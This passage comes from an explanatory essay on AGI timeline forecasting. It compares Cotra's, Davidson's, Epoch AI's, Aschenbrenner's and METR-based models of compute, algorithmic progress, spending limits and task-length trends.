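Growth in budgets and algorithmic progress are therefore not independent, although the usual calculation of effective compute treats them as separate factors. The measured rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. As training budgets grow, modern mixture-of-experts transformers improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays twofold.

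Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, so algorithmic progress should be counted from that year. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the switch to transformers, the largest single gain in the historical record, cannot lower her requirement again. By the paper's estimates, a better balance between model size and data cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and mixture-of-experts cut it by a factor of 2. Together these give about a sevenfold gain in three years, compared with 27-fold at a rate of 3× a year. Better training data, which the paper tentatively puts at up to threefold, would close most of the difference. If the true rate since 2020 has been 2× a year instead of 3×, the medium-horizon date without a cap is about 2036 instead of 2032.

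The evidence for this lower rate also has limits. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and the LSTMs might have scaled better with more tuning. The analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Its estimate of data's contribution may also be too low. In September 2026, Patel and Han argued that most progress in pre-training was coming from better data.

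One commenter on Karnofsky's reply had already called scaling Yudkowsky's best point against Cotra, arguing that her framework gave too much weight to enlarging existing designs and too little to finding ones that scale better. The transformer is the clearest example of such a design, and small experiments would have understated its value. If the same is true of the next one, slower growth in training budgets would delay its discovery as well as reduce its value.

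## Tom Davidson's model of AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's model assumes that chips and algorithms improve at the same rate however much of the research AI does. Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. In his model, AI systems that still fall short of AGI take over part of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so their successors arrive sooner.

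Davidson mainly wanted to know how suddenly AI would change the economy, so he estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His simulations gave a median of about three years, as well as a date for full automation. Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counted a task as automatable if automating it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Cognitive tasks include the thinking involved in manual jobs, such as working out why a pipe leaks, but not the physical work, such as lifting a new pipe into place.

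### From effective compute to a share of tasks

The model ranks AI systems by the effective compute used to train them, and systems trained with more can do a larger share of tasks. Davidson's best guess was that AI could do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶, assuming the algorithms of 2020. He called the factor of 10,000 between these figures the effective FLOP gap. The model's code uses a formula to set the other thresholds. Under this formula, AI can automate no tasks below 10³⁰ FLOP, 5% at about 4 × 10³⁰ and half at about 5 × 10³³. The thresholds for research tasks are slightly lower.

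The figure of 10³⁶ still comes from the biological anchors. Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's median requirement as about 10³⁵ FLOP, and Davidson assumed his milestone needed ten times as much as hers. For his simulations, he used her whole probability distribution, shifted by that factor of ten. He also cut from 10% to 4% the chance that even evolution's computation would be too little. Like Cotra, he assumed that existing kinds of training methods would produce the software given enough effective compute.

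Davidson had only weak evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or almost five orders of magnitude. He got a smaller estimate from human brains. A brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120 if the pattern held that far. He thought this would be enough to cross the gap, and that a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude. But if the easiest fifth of tasks needed only quick feedback in training and the hardest needed feedback after a month, the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude. He settled on four and considered one to eight plausible.

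### The feedback loop

Davidson calculated progress in algorithms and in computation per dollar from the effort that goes into research. Epoch AI uses a similar relationship in its later GATE model, where the equation for chips is

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

H is the computation a dollar buys, I is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant fitted to current growth. The exponent φ measures how much harder further progress becomes as chips improve, and λ accounts for researchers hindering one another's work. If spending grows steadily, H eventually grows λ/φ times as fast as spending. Davidson estimated this ratio at about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software, so each doubling of cumulative research spending yields roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, or 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

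When AI does the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. If AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to software efficiency S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ − φ). Progress accelerates if λ/φ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Kurzweil's model of knowledge and computing power depended on an exponent in much the same way, and he simply chose its value. Davidson improved on this by estimating the ratio from data, but his estimate of 1.25 is close to 1, and he called one of the estimates behind it "shaky".

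AI can also speed up research before it is able to do all of it. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, until the remaining human work holds everything up. The most this can multiply output by is

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that describes how severe the bottleneck is. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

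A huge number of AIs could work as researchers, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. In an example that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Davidson supposes that AGI takes 10³² FLOP to train over four months and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run. A tenth of the training hardware could then run 100 million copies. He assumes that doubling software efficiency would by then take four million years of human work, 100 times as much as in 2023. That is about two weeks of work for each copy, though Davidson says about a month.

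In Davidson's model, spending on AI grows slowly until AI can automate about 6% of tasks, when investors "wake up" to its value. After that, the largest training run's share of the world's computing triples each year up to a limit, and total spending on computation doubles about every three years.

In a rough calculation that leaves out AI's own contribution, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% takes eight years. Further bottlenecks in the full model raise this to about 12 years, and AI's contribution to research and economic growth then reduces it to about five.

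### The original dates

Using Davidson's best guesses for the inputs, the model predicted that AI could automate all cognitive tasks in 2044. When he varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, the median was 2043, with a 10% chance by 2029 and at least a 10% chance that it would not happen this century. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the original forecast as 2040. That date is probably earlier because it assumes that an AI model can make up for less training by running for longer on a task. Davidson estimated that this assumption would bring his best guess forward by about five years.

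For the same training requirement, Cotra's method gave 2050, six years later than Davidson's best guess. Davidson's dates also depend less on the requirement. In his comparison, raising it from about 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP moves Cotra's date from 2043 to 2062 and Davidson's from 2038 to 2050. Davidson's date moves less partly because he also widened the gap from three orders of magnitude to six, which lets weaker systems start helping with research earlier.

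However, Davidson repeated Cotra's main mistake by assuming that software efficiency doubled only every 2.5 years, even though most measurements suggested one to two years. He was also too cautious about spending. His model had investors waking up to AI around 2034, which Scott Alexander called "way too conservative" when he reviewed the model on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. Davidson had put yearly investment in AI in the tens of billions of dollars, but Epoch AI estimates that major AI companies spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024.

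Alexander was also suspicious that the median of 2043 matched prevailing opinion so closely. The model has 16 main inputs and about 50 others, so a forecaster who got a strange result could easily find some to reconsider.

### The 2025 re-run

In 2025 another forecaster re-ran the model with Epoch AI's data and an estimate of what AI could already do.

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
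| Effective compute grows about 12× a year instead of 2.5× | late 2034 |
| AI systems of 2024 can automate 2.5% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Average of three scenarios, two with slowing growth | about 2030 |

The growth figure combines a four- to fivefold yearly increase in training compute with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. The forecaster assumed that research inputs grew 2.4-fold a year in order to reproduce the threefold improvement (2.4^1.25 is about 3), so the assumption is not independent evidence for that improvement.

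The second change replaced the biological anchor with a guess about current systems. The forecaster estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective training compute and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% of tasks to all of them requires about six orders of magnitude more compute. Placing the 2024 systems near the bottom of that curve lowers the requirement for full automation to 2 × 10³² FLOP, one five-thousandth of Davidson's figure.

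The forecaster thought the true share was between 1% and 10% but admitted that the estimate was hard to ground in data. As a check, the forecaster considered what researchers would pay for AI. If it could do 1% of the work of someone earning $500,000 a year, it might be worth about $500 a month, and the forecaster suspected that researchers would pay more. But people may pay for a tool that makes them faster even if it cannot complete any of their tasks alone.

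Some reduction in the requirement was justified. On Davidson's original curve, a system with 10²⁷ FLOP could automate nothing, yet by late 2024 AI was doing some useful programming. But this shows only that automation begins at a lower level of compute than he thought. Automation could begin at 10²⁷ FLOP and still need 10³⁶ to finish, if the curve covers nine orders of magnitude instead of six. If effective compute grows 12× a year without help from AI, getting from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³² FLOP would take about five years, and getting to 10³⁶ would take a little over eight. The choice between these two requirements matters less than in the original model because effective compute is growing so quickly.

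The headline date of 2030 is an average of three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035. The earliest scenario, which has already failed, assumed that AI systems in 2024 could automate 10% of AI research and that growth would not slow. In the middle scenario, yearly growth in training compute falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s, as budgets and energy supplies come under strain.

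These scenarios largely leave out Davidson's feedback loop because the forecaster calculated them in a spreadsheet that includes AI's help with research only near the end. In the middle scenario, that help brings full automation forward by only one or two years. The early date comes mostly from the lower requirement and fast growth in effective compute.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, applies a similar feedback loop to the world economy. *GATE* cites Moravec's 1976 essay and Cotra's report as inspirations for linking computation to the tasks AI can do. Its default requirement for full automation, about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, is also based on Cotra's report. In the model, a planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to make people as well off as possible over time, rather than investors starting to invest heavily in AI at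 a fixed point. According to AI Futures Project, GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings.

That date depends on unrealistic spending. The planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task, so under the default settings it immediately devotes 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. This is about 100 times what AI companies spent on computing in 2024. Epoch AI acknowledged the problem when it announced GATE and advised against treating the results as precise predictions. Users can reduce early investment by making investors less certain. An Epoch AI researcher later wrote that the model has over forty parameters and that its optional extras can make the simulation especially unstable.

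GATE's assumption about when automation begins is also partly circular. The default threshold is about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI chose it partly because earlier work, including Davidson's, suggested that AI might be able to automate a substantial amount of work within a decade, and training runs would reach about that size in a decade at current growth rates. GATE therefore calculates the date of automation from a threshold that is partly based on earlier forecasts of that date.

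### Tasks, bottlenecks and data

The share of tasks that AI can automate is hard to measure. In 2023 Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market that AI could automate less than 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks. The re-run looked only at AI research, which is probably easier to automate, and used the result to set the requirement for the whole economy. The set of tasks also changes. AI that could do all the cognitive work of 2020 might leave people with new kinds of work, including new kinds of research, but the model's rapid acceleration depends on the assumption that nothing is left for them to do. Davidson suggested including new tasks in the training requirement, but a forecaster would then have to know which tasks will exist when AGI arrives, which depends partly on when it arrives.

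Bottlenecks could make AI much less useful to research than Davidson assumed. If ρ is −1.25 instead of −0.5, automating half the tasks multiplies output by at most about 3.5 instead of 8. AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments and long training runs, and Davidson left out delays in putting new systems to work. He called his estimate of how much a shortage of equipment would limit research a "wild guess".

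These objections affect how quickly AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks more than they affect the date it reaches 100%. In Davidson's model, a tenfold increase in research effort counts as a fivefold increase because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it counts as only a 1.3-fold increase, the date moves from 2040 to 2045. In the re-run's middle scenario, the feedback loop brings the date forward by only a year or two, so even severe bottlenecks could not cause a long delay.

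A shortage of suitable data could delay AGI more. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI modelled data separately, so in both models, AI can automate any task given enough effective compute. If some jobs leave few records to learn from and are hard to simulate, AI may remain unable to do them even as training runs grow. Davidson acknowledged this and suggested that a fuller model could measure the gap in both computation and data.

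### A gap nobody has measured

Davidson found that the training requirement and the size of the gap were the two inputs that most affected the speed of the transition. The gap also affects the date, sometimes counterintuitively. If researchers discovered that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but learned nothing new about the easiest 20%, the requirement would rise to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap would widen to seven orders of magnitude. In the model, investors would then start rapidly increasing their spending on AI about two and a half years earlier.

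This happens because the code uses the size of the gap above 20% to calculate the thresholds below 20%. Widening the gap lowers the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks from about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹, even though there is no new evidence about those tasks. Davidson chose this shape partly for convenience and did not expect it to be accurate. The formula would be easy to fix, but to measure the gap, researchers would still need reliable estimates of the share of tasks AI can automate at two or more levels of effective compute. The 2025 re-run had only a rough guess for one level.

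## Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument and the limits on training budgets

Davidson's model depends on the share of human work AI can do at each level of effective compute, which nobody had measured. Leopold Aschenbrenner used a simpler measure in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He compared successive language models with schoolchildren and asked how capable the models would become after a few more years of similar growth. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he expected such a system to be able to do almost any remote job.

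OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gave him a financial interest in persuading people, but most of his inputs were public estimates, so anyone could check his arithmetic.

### Counting orders of magnitude

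Aschenbrenner split progress into three parts. The first two, training compute and better algorithms, multiply to give effective compute. The third, which he called "unhobbling", covers changes that let a model make fuller use of abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step or using a web browser. The first three rows of the table are in orders of magnitude.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
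|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner extended trends in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly tripled, every year. Together, these trends give a 10-fold increase a year, or 10,000-fold in four years, but his best guess was 100,000-fold. The extra factor of ten appears if the count starts in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, because the end of 2027 is more than five years later. GPT-2 came out only about three and a half years before GPT-4 finished training, so the jump from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 covers about 50% more time than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

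Aschenbrenner gave no yearly rate for unhobbling, which makes this part of his forecast hard to test. He thought its effect was about as large as that of the other two parts, and cited tests by METR in which the success rate of agents built on the same GPT-4 base model rose from 5% to nearly 40% through further training and better tools.

In 2024 a model could usefully think for only a few hundred tokens when answering, which Aschenbrenner equated with a few minutes of human work. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. In the board game Hex, about 16 times as much computation during play can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. If language models followed the same rule, he argued, thinking 10,000 times as long would be worth about 1,000 times the training compute. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to think for longer.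 Three months after he published this argument, OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to do this.

### Schoolchildren as the anchor

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary school student and GPT-4 with a smart high school student. He reasoned that if about five orders of magnitude had taken models from preschool to the end of high school, five more could take them to the level of PhDs and experts. He noted that models were developing about three times as fast as a child.

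Aschenbrenner wrote that forecasting AGI was "no longer about estimates of human brain size", and the brain plays no part in his calculation. But he still compares models with people, and that comparison implies a compute requirement. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10³⁰⁻⁵ FLOP to train, so five more orders of magnitude would be 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with GPT-4's algorithms. If algorithms improved about tenfold between 2020 and GPT-4, that is equivalent to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP with the methods of 2020. Cotra's median for a brain-sized network that learns from quick feedback was 10³¹ FLOP. The two forecasts therefore reach similar requirements from very different starting points, although Aschenbrenner also counted on unhobbling.

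The comparison with schoolchildren depends heavily on the task. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, while GPT-4 scored between 42% and 53%. But GPT-4 solved only about 2% of the real programming tasks in the SWE-Bench benchmark, unless developers built extra software around it. "Smart high-school student" is a loose average of these different results. Aschenbrenner admitted that such comparisons were "difficult and flawed", but his forecast relies on them alone to turn compute into ability.

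The scaling laws do not show that equal multiples of compute bring equal gains in ability. By the formula Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, a 100,000-fold increase in compute cuts a model's error by 44%. A second increase of the same size cuts the remaining error by 44%, an absolute reduction only a little over half as large as the first. Aschenbrenner answered that scores on practical tests also follow smooth curves when plotted suitably. OpenAI had found such a curve for programming problems over a millionfold range of compute. These curves make test scores easier to predict but, like the scaling laws, do not establish a threshold for AGI.

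Aschenbrenner's strongest evidence was that people who doubted the trend had been wrong. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, and professional forecasters expected only modest progress within a year. By mid-2022 the best score was 50%. This is a good reason to expect models to keep improving quickly, but it does not show how capable they will be after five more orders of magnitude.

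### Growth that can happen only once

Aschenbrenner had once thought it unreasonable to expect AGI in the 2020s in particular. He changed his mind because he came to think forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years. Moore's law at its best had supplied 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, and he expected about ten in the 2020s.

Aschenbrenner argued that this growth could not continue for long. Companies could go from spending $1 million on a model to building a cluster for $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that, budgets could grow only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers had made large one-time gains by specialising chips for AI and using less precise arithmetic. Algorithms would improve more slowly once most of the available scientific talent was working on them.

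Suppose AGI is equally likely to need any amount from 0 to 14 orders of magnitude more effective compute than was available at the start of 2024. If effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030, it will increase by seven orders of magnitude. The chance of AGI is then about 7% in each of those years and 50% by the end of 2030. If growth then slows to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the chance drops to under 2% a year, and the remaining seven orders of magnitude take 28 years.

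With a range of 28 orders of magnitude, the years before 2031 are still the most likely, but the chance of AGI by then is only 25%. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that AGI is more likely in any one year of this decade than in any one year of the next, but it cannot show that AGI is likely this decade. Aschenbrenner accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the median date.

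Moravec and Kurzweil expected computation to keep getting cheaper for decades, so if their estimate of the computation required was ten times too low, the predicted date would slip by a few years. For Aschenbrenner, the same error would mean a delay of about one year before 2030 and several years afterwards. Cotra had included a limit on spending, but spending doesn't reach it in her model until about 2042, whereas Aschenbrenner expected spending to approach its limit around 2030.

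The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Progress equal to the first six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI's price trend implies a similar slowdown. If budgets grow 2% a year and a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, training compute grows about 1.5× a year, which on a logarithmic scale is roughly a quarter of the recent rate of 5× a year.

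This prediction of a slowdown assumes that AI does not speed up the economy or research enough to pay for continued growth in training budgets. If it does, as in Davidson's model, the limit on spending rises.

### Power, chips, data and latency

Aschenbrenner projected the size of the largest training clusters by extrapolating the growth in compute. He measured them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

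| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| about 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| about 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| about 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| about 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The last cluster in Aschenbrenner's table would use more than 20% of the electricity the United States currently produces. Two months after the essay, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. That growth would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, the same increase as in the table.

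| Limit | Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 | Largest possible run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | unavoidable delays within each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

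Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible and that power would be the first limit to bind, followed by chips. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. But chips would be four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic would halve the energy again, and training would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

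27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 GW

Aschenbrenner's figure for a similar increase in compute was 100 GW, because he assumed that power would grow as fast as computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimate is more realistic about chips and training time, so the power problem is probably much smaller than he suggested. His cost figure is also too low. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical 1 GW data centre costs $38 billion to build. At that price, 100 GW would cost $3.8 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy about 26 GW.

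Aschenbrenner thought American natural gas could supply even 100 GW. He estimated that 40 rigs could drill the roughly 1,200 new wells needed in less than a year, and he expected developers to build the most efficient gas power plants in about two years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his predictions, credits him with seeing early that power would be a tighter limit than chips. But it also reports that the wait for large gas turbines has reached six years, so he was too optimistic about how quickly anyone could solve the problem.

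His main doubt was whether there would be enough training data. Llama 3 had been trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and a large public archive of the web contained only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating text helps less each time, and hardly at all after about 16 repetitions. He saw a real chance that progress would stall, but he expected companies to find ways for models to learn more from less data, for instance by practising on problems. Epoch AI's higher estimate relies on using more of the web, repeated text, and images and video.

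Disputes over electricity can also delay individual projects. When Amazon sought 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300 MW. They argued that the deal let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs. Epoch AI thought such disputes might discourage similar deals.

Companies can also choose to slow down. Tech Brew reported in 2026 that OpenAI had paused some training of its then unreleased Astra models because of safety concerns. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* still found continued growth feasible, but it listed regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trends might break.

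### Money and building time

Large projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. A company can rent a small cluster almost at once and buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. A very large data centre takes two to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors who are unsure of the returns will want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. If OpenAI kept growing at its earlier rate, one company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, but with these delays it would take until around 2035.

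So far, spending has sped up. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

One reason is that the leading AI companies can take over existing computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

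This can't continue for long. If two companies have 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument that the surge is temporary.

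Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projects over $1 trillion for 2027. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year by mid-2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. If it kept growing by 70% a year, the cloud companies' recent rate, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, which matches Aschenbrenner's figure for that year and equals roughly 7% of current world output. A few more years of growth at that rate would take it far beyond what any economy could afford.

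There are signs of financial strain. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the largest cloud companies' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. OpenAI lost $12.3 billion in the second quarter on revenue of about $6.7 billion. But an Epoch AI researcher concluded from a case study of Anthropic's expansion that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's researchers also estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only three- to fourfold. Such strong demand makes a sudden collapse in spending less likely, but it does not remove the long-run limit.

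### The projections for 2025 and 2026

Aschenbrenner's projections of computing power and investment have held up well.

| Quantity | Aschenbrenner's projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, mid-2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on his trend | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 |
| Largest cluster, about 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.1 million at one site |
| World investment in AI, about 2026 | $500 billion a year | approaching $1 trillion a year |
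| OpenAI's revenue | $10 billion a year by early 2025 | $13 billion a year by August 2025 |
| One big technology company's AI revenue | $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | about $46 billion a year at Anthropic |

The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and projects about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2028. Aschenbrenner's trend gives about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for mid-2026 and ten times that for mid-2028, so training compute is still close to his trend.

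The single site with the most computing capacity is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, it would reach Aschenbrenner's 10 million H100-equivalents around the middle of 2028. But Meta's Hyperion, the largest site that Epoch AI expected for the start of 2028, would have only 3.7 million. A company could still assemble a larger cluster by connecting several sites.

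Revenue grew extremely fast but missed Aschenbrenner's dates. Anthropic took in over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lipschultz and Metz's *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (2026). By late August, OpenAI's annual revenue rate had passed $40 billion, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Neither company was near the $100 billion a year he had forecast for the middle of 2026. Even his own growth rule, under which revenue starts at $2 billion a year in February 2024 and doubles every six months, reaches $100 billion only at the end of 2026.

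Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AI ability are harder to score. He predicted that machines would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, though the version on his website has "many college graduates", which is much easier to satisfy. He was clearly right that models would reach the level of experts within a generation or two on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Experts score about 80% in their own fields, and GPT-5 scored 88.4%.

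Critics have questioned whether bigger training runs were still producing better models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One reply is that xAI lacked some of its competitors' better algorithms, and another is that other companies wanted to experiment to find good methods before paying for a very large run. Aschenbrenner counted algorithms as well as compute, so Grok 4 does not contradict his argument. But, as with GPT-5, the size of the training run was a poor guide to the model's ability.

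Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by the end of 2027. He expected a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company like a new employee and complete projects on its own over several weeks. The shift from chatbots to agents is under way. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported explosive growth in demand for the leading language models, particularly for coding and agentic tasks. But this demand does not show that agents can do a whole job unsupervised for weeks, as his forecast requires.

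## Forecasts from task length and research speed-up, 2025 to 2026

Aschenbrenner's remote worker would have to finish projects that take a person several weeks. In 2025 METR introduced a way to measure how far models are from this. METR sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, then used the trend in time horizons, in place of comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate programming.

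### How METR measures task length

METR's tasks come from software engineering and machine learning, and the shortest take a person about a second. For the original set, METR had people carry out 148 of the 169 tasks to see how long they took and estimated the times for the rest, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. An AI agent, which is a model that can run programs and use other software, usually attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

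success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the success rate is one half. Some forecasters prefer the horizon at 80% success, which is shorter, and is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1. Horizons are always measured in a person's hours, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in much less time.

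METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, and every 118 days since 2024. In 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months. The slowest of these rates multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year and the fastest by almost 11. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fastest rate implies at least one of three things: models can exhaust the benchmarks without reaching AGI, the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

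The measure has some known faults. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, noted in the group's December 2025 post that the people METR timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. A model's reported horizon can also fall when the model improves. If it gets better only at short tasks, for example, the fitted curve becomes steeper and may cross 50% success at a shorter task length. Kokotajlo guessed that neither problem made much difference in practice.

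### AI 2027 and the model that followed it

The group became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that described step by step how AI might automate coding in early 2027 and far surpass people at every cognitive task within about a year. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. By publication Kokotajlo's had slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s.

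The date in *AI 2027* came more from judgement than from a model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland recalled Kokotajlo's view that AI was already very good at most things except long sequences of actions, and mainly needed training in those. The team finished its numerical forecast of the date late in the project, and Lifland said it served mostly to explain their reasoning.

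The group's AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, makes the calculation explicit. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is much narrower than AGI. The forecaster chooses the time horizon such a system would need, and the model estimates the effective compute required from how time horizons have risen with effective compute in past systems. It then projects effective compute from training budgets, the computation available for experiments, and the work of human and AI researchers. As in Davidson's model, AI does a growing share of the software research. In most simulations, better software contributes more of the progress towards AGI than larger training runs do.

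Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. At 80% success, Kokotajlo's central estimate was three years of human work, and Lifland's was about 125 years. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. The table extends the trend from there at two constant rates, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

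| Horizon needed | Doublings from 3 hours | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 9.4 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| 3 years | 11.0 | late 2029 | late 2032 |
| 125 years | 16.3 | late 2031 | late 2035 |

The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of about 40, a gap that growth at the faster rate would close in less than two years. As long as the trend continues, the forecast date therefore depends little on the exact requirement. Sandberg and Bostrom relied on the same reasoning when they wrote that exact numbers for the brain were unnecessary.

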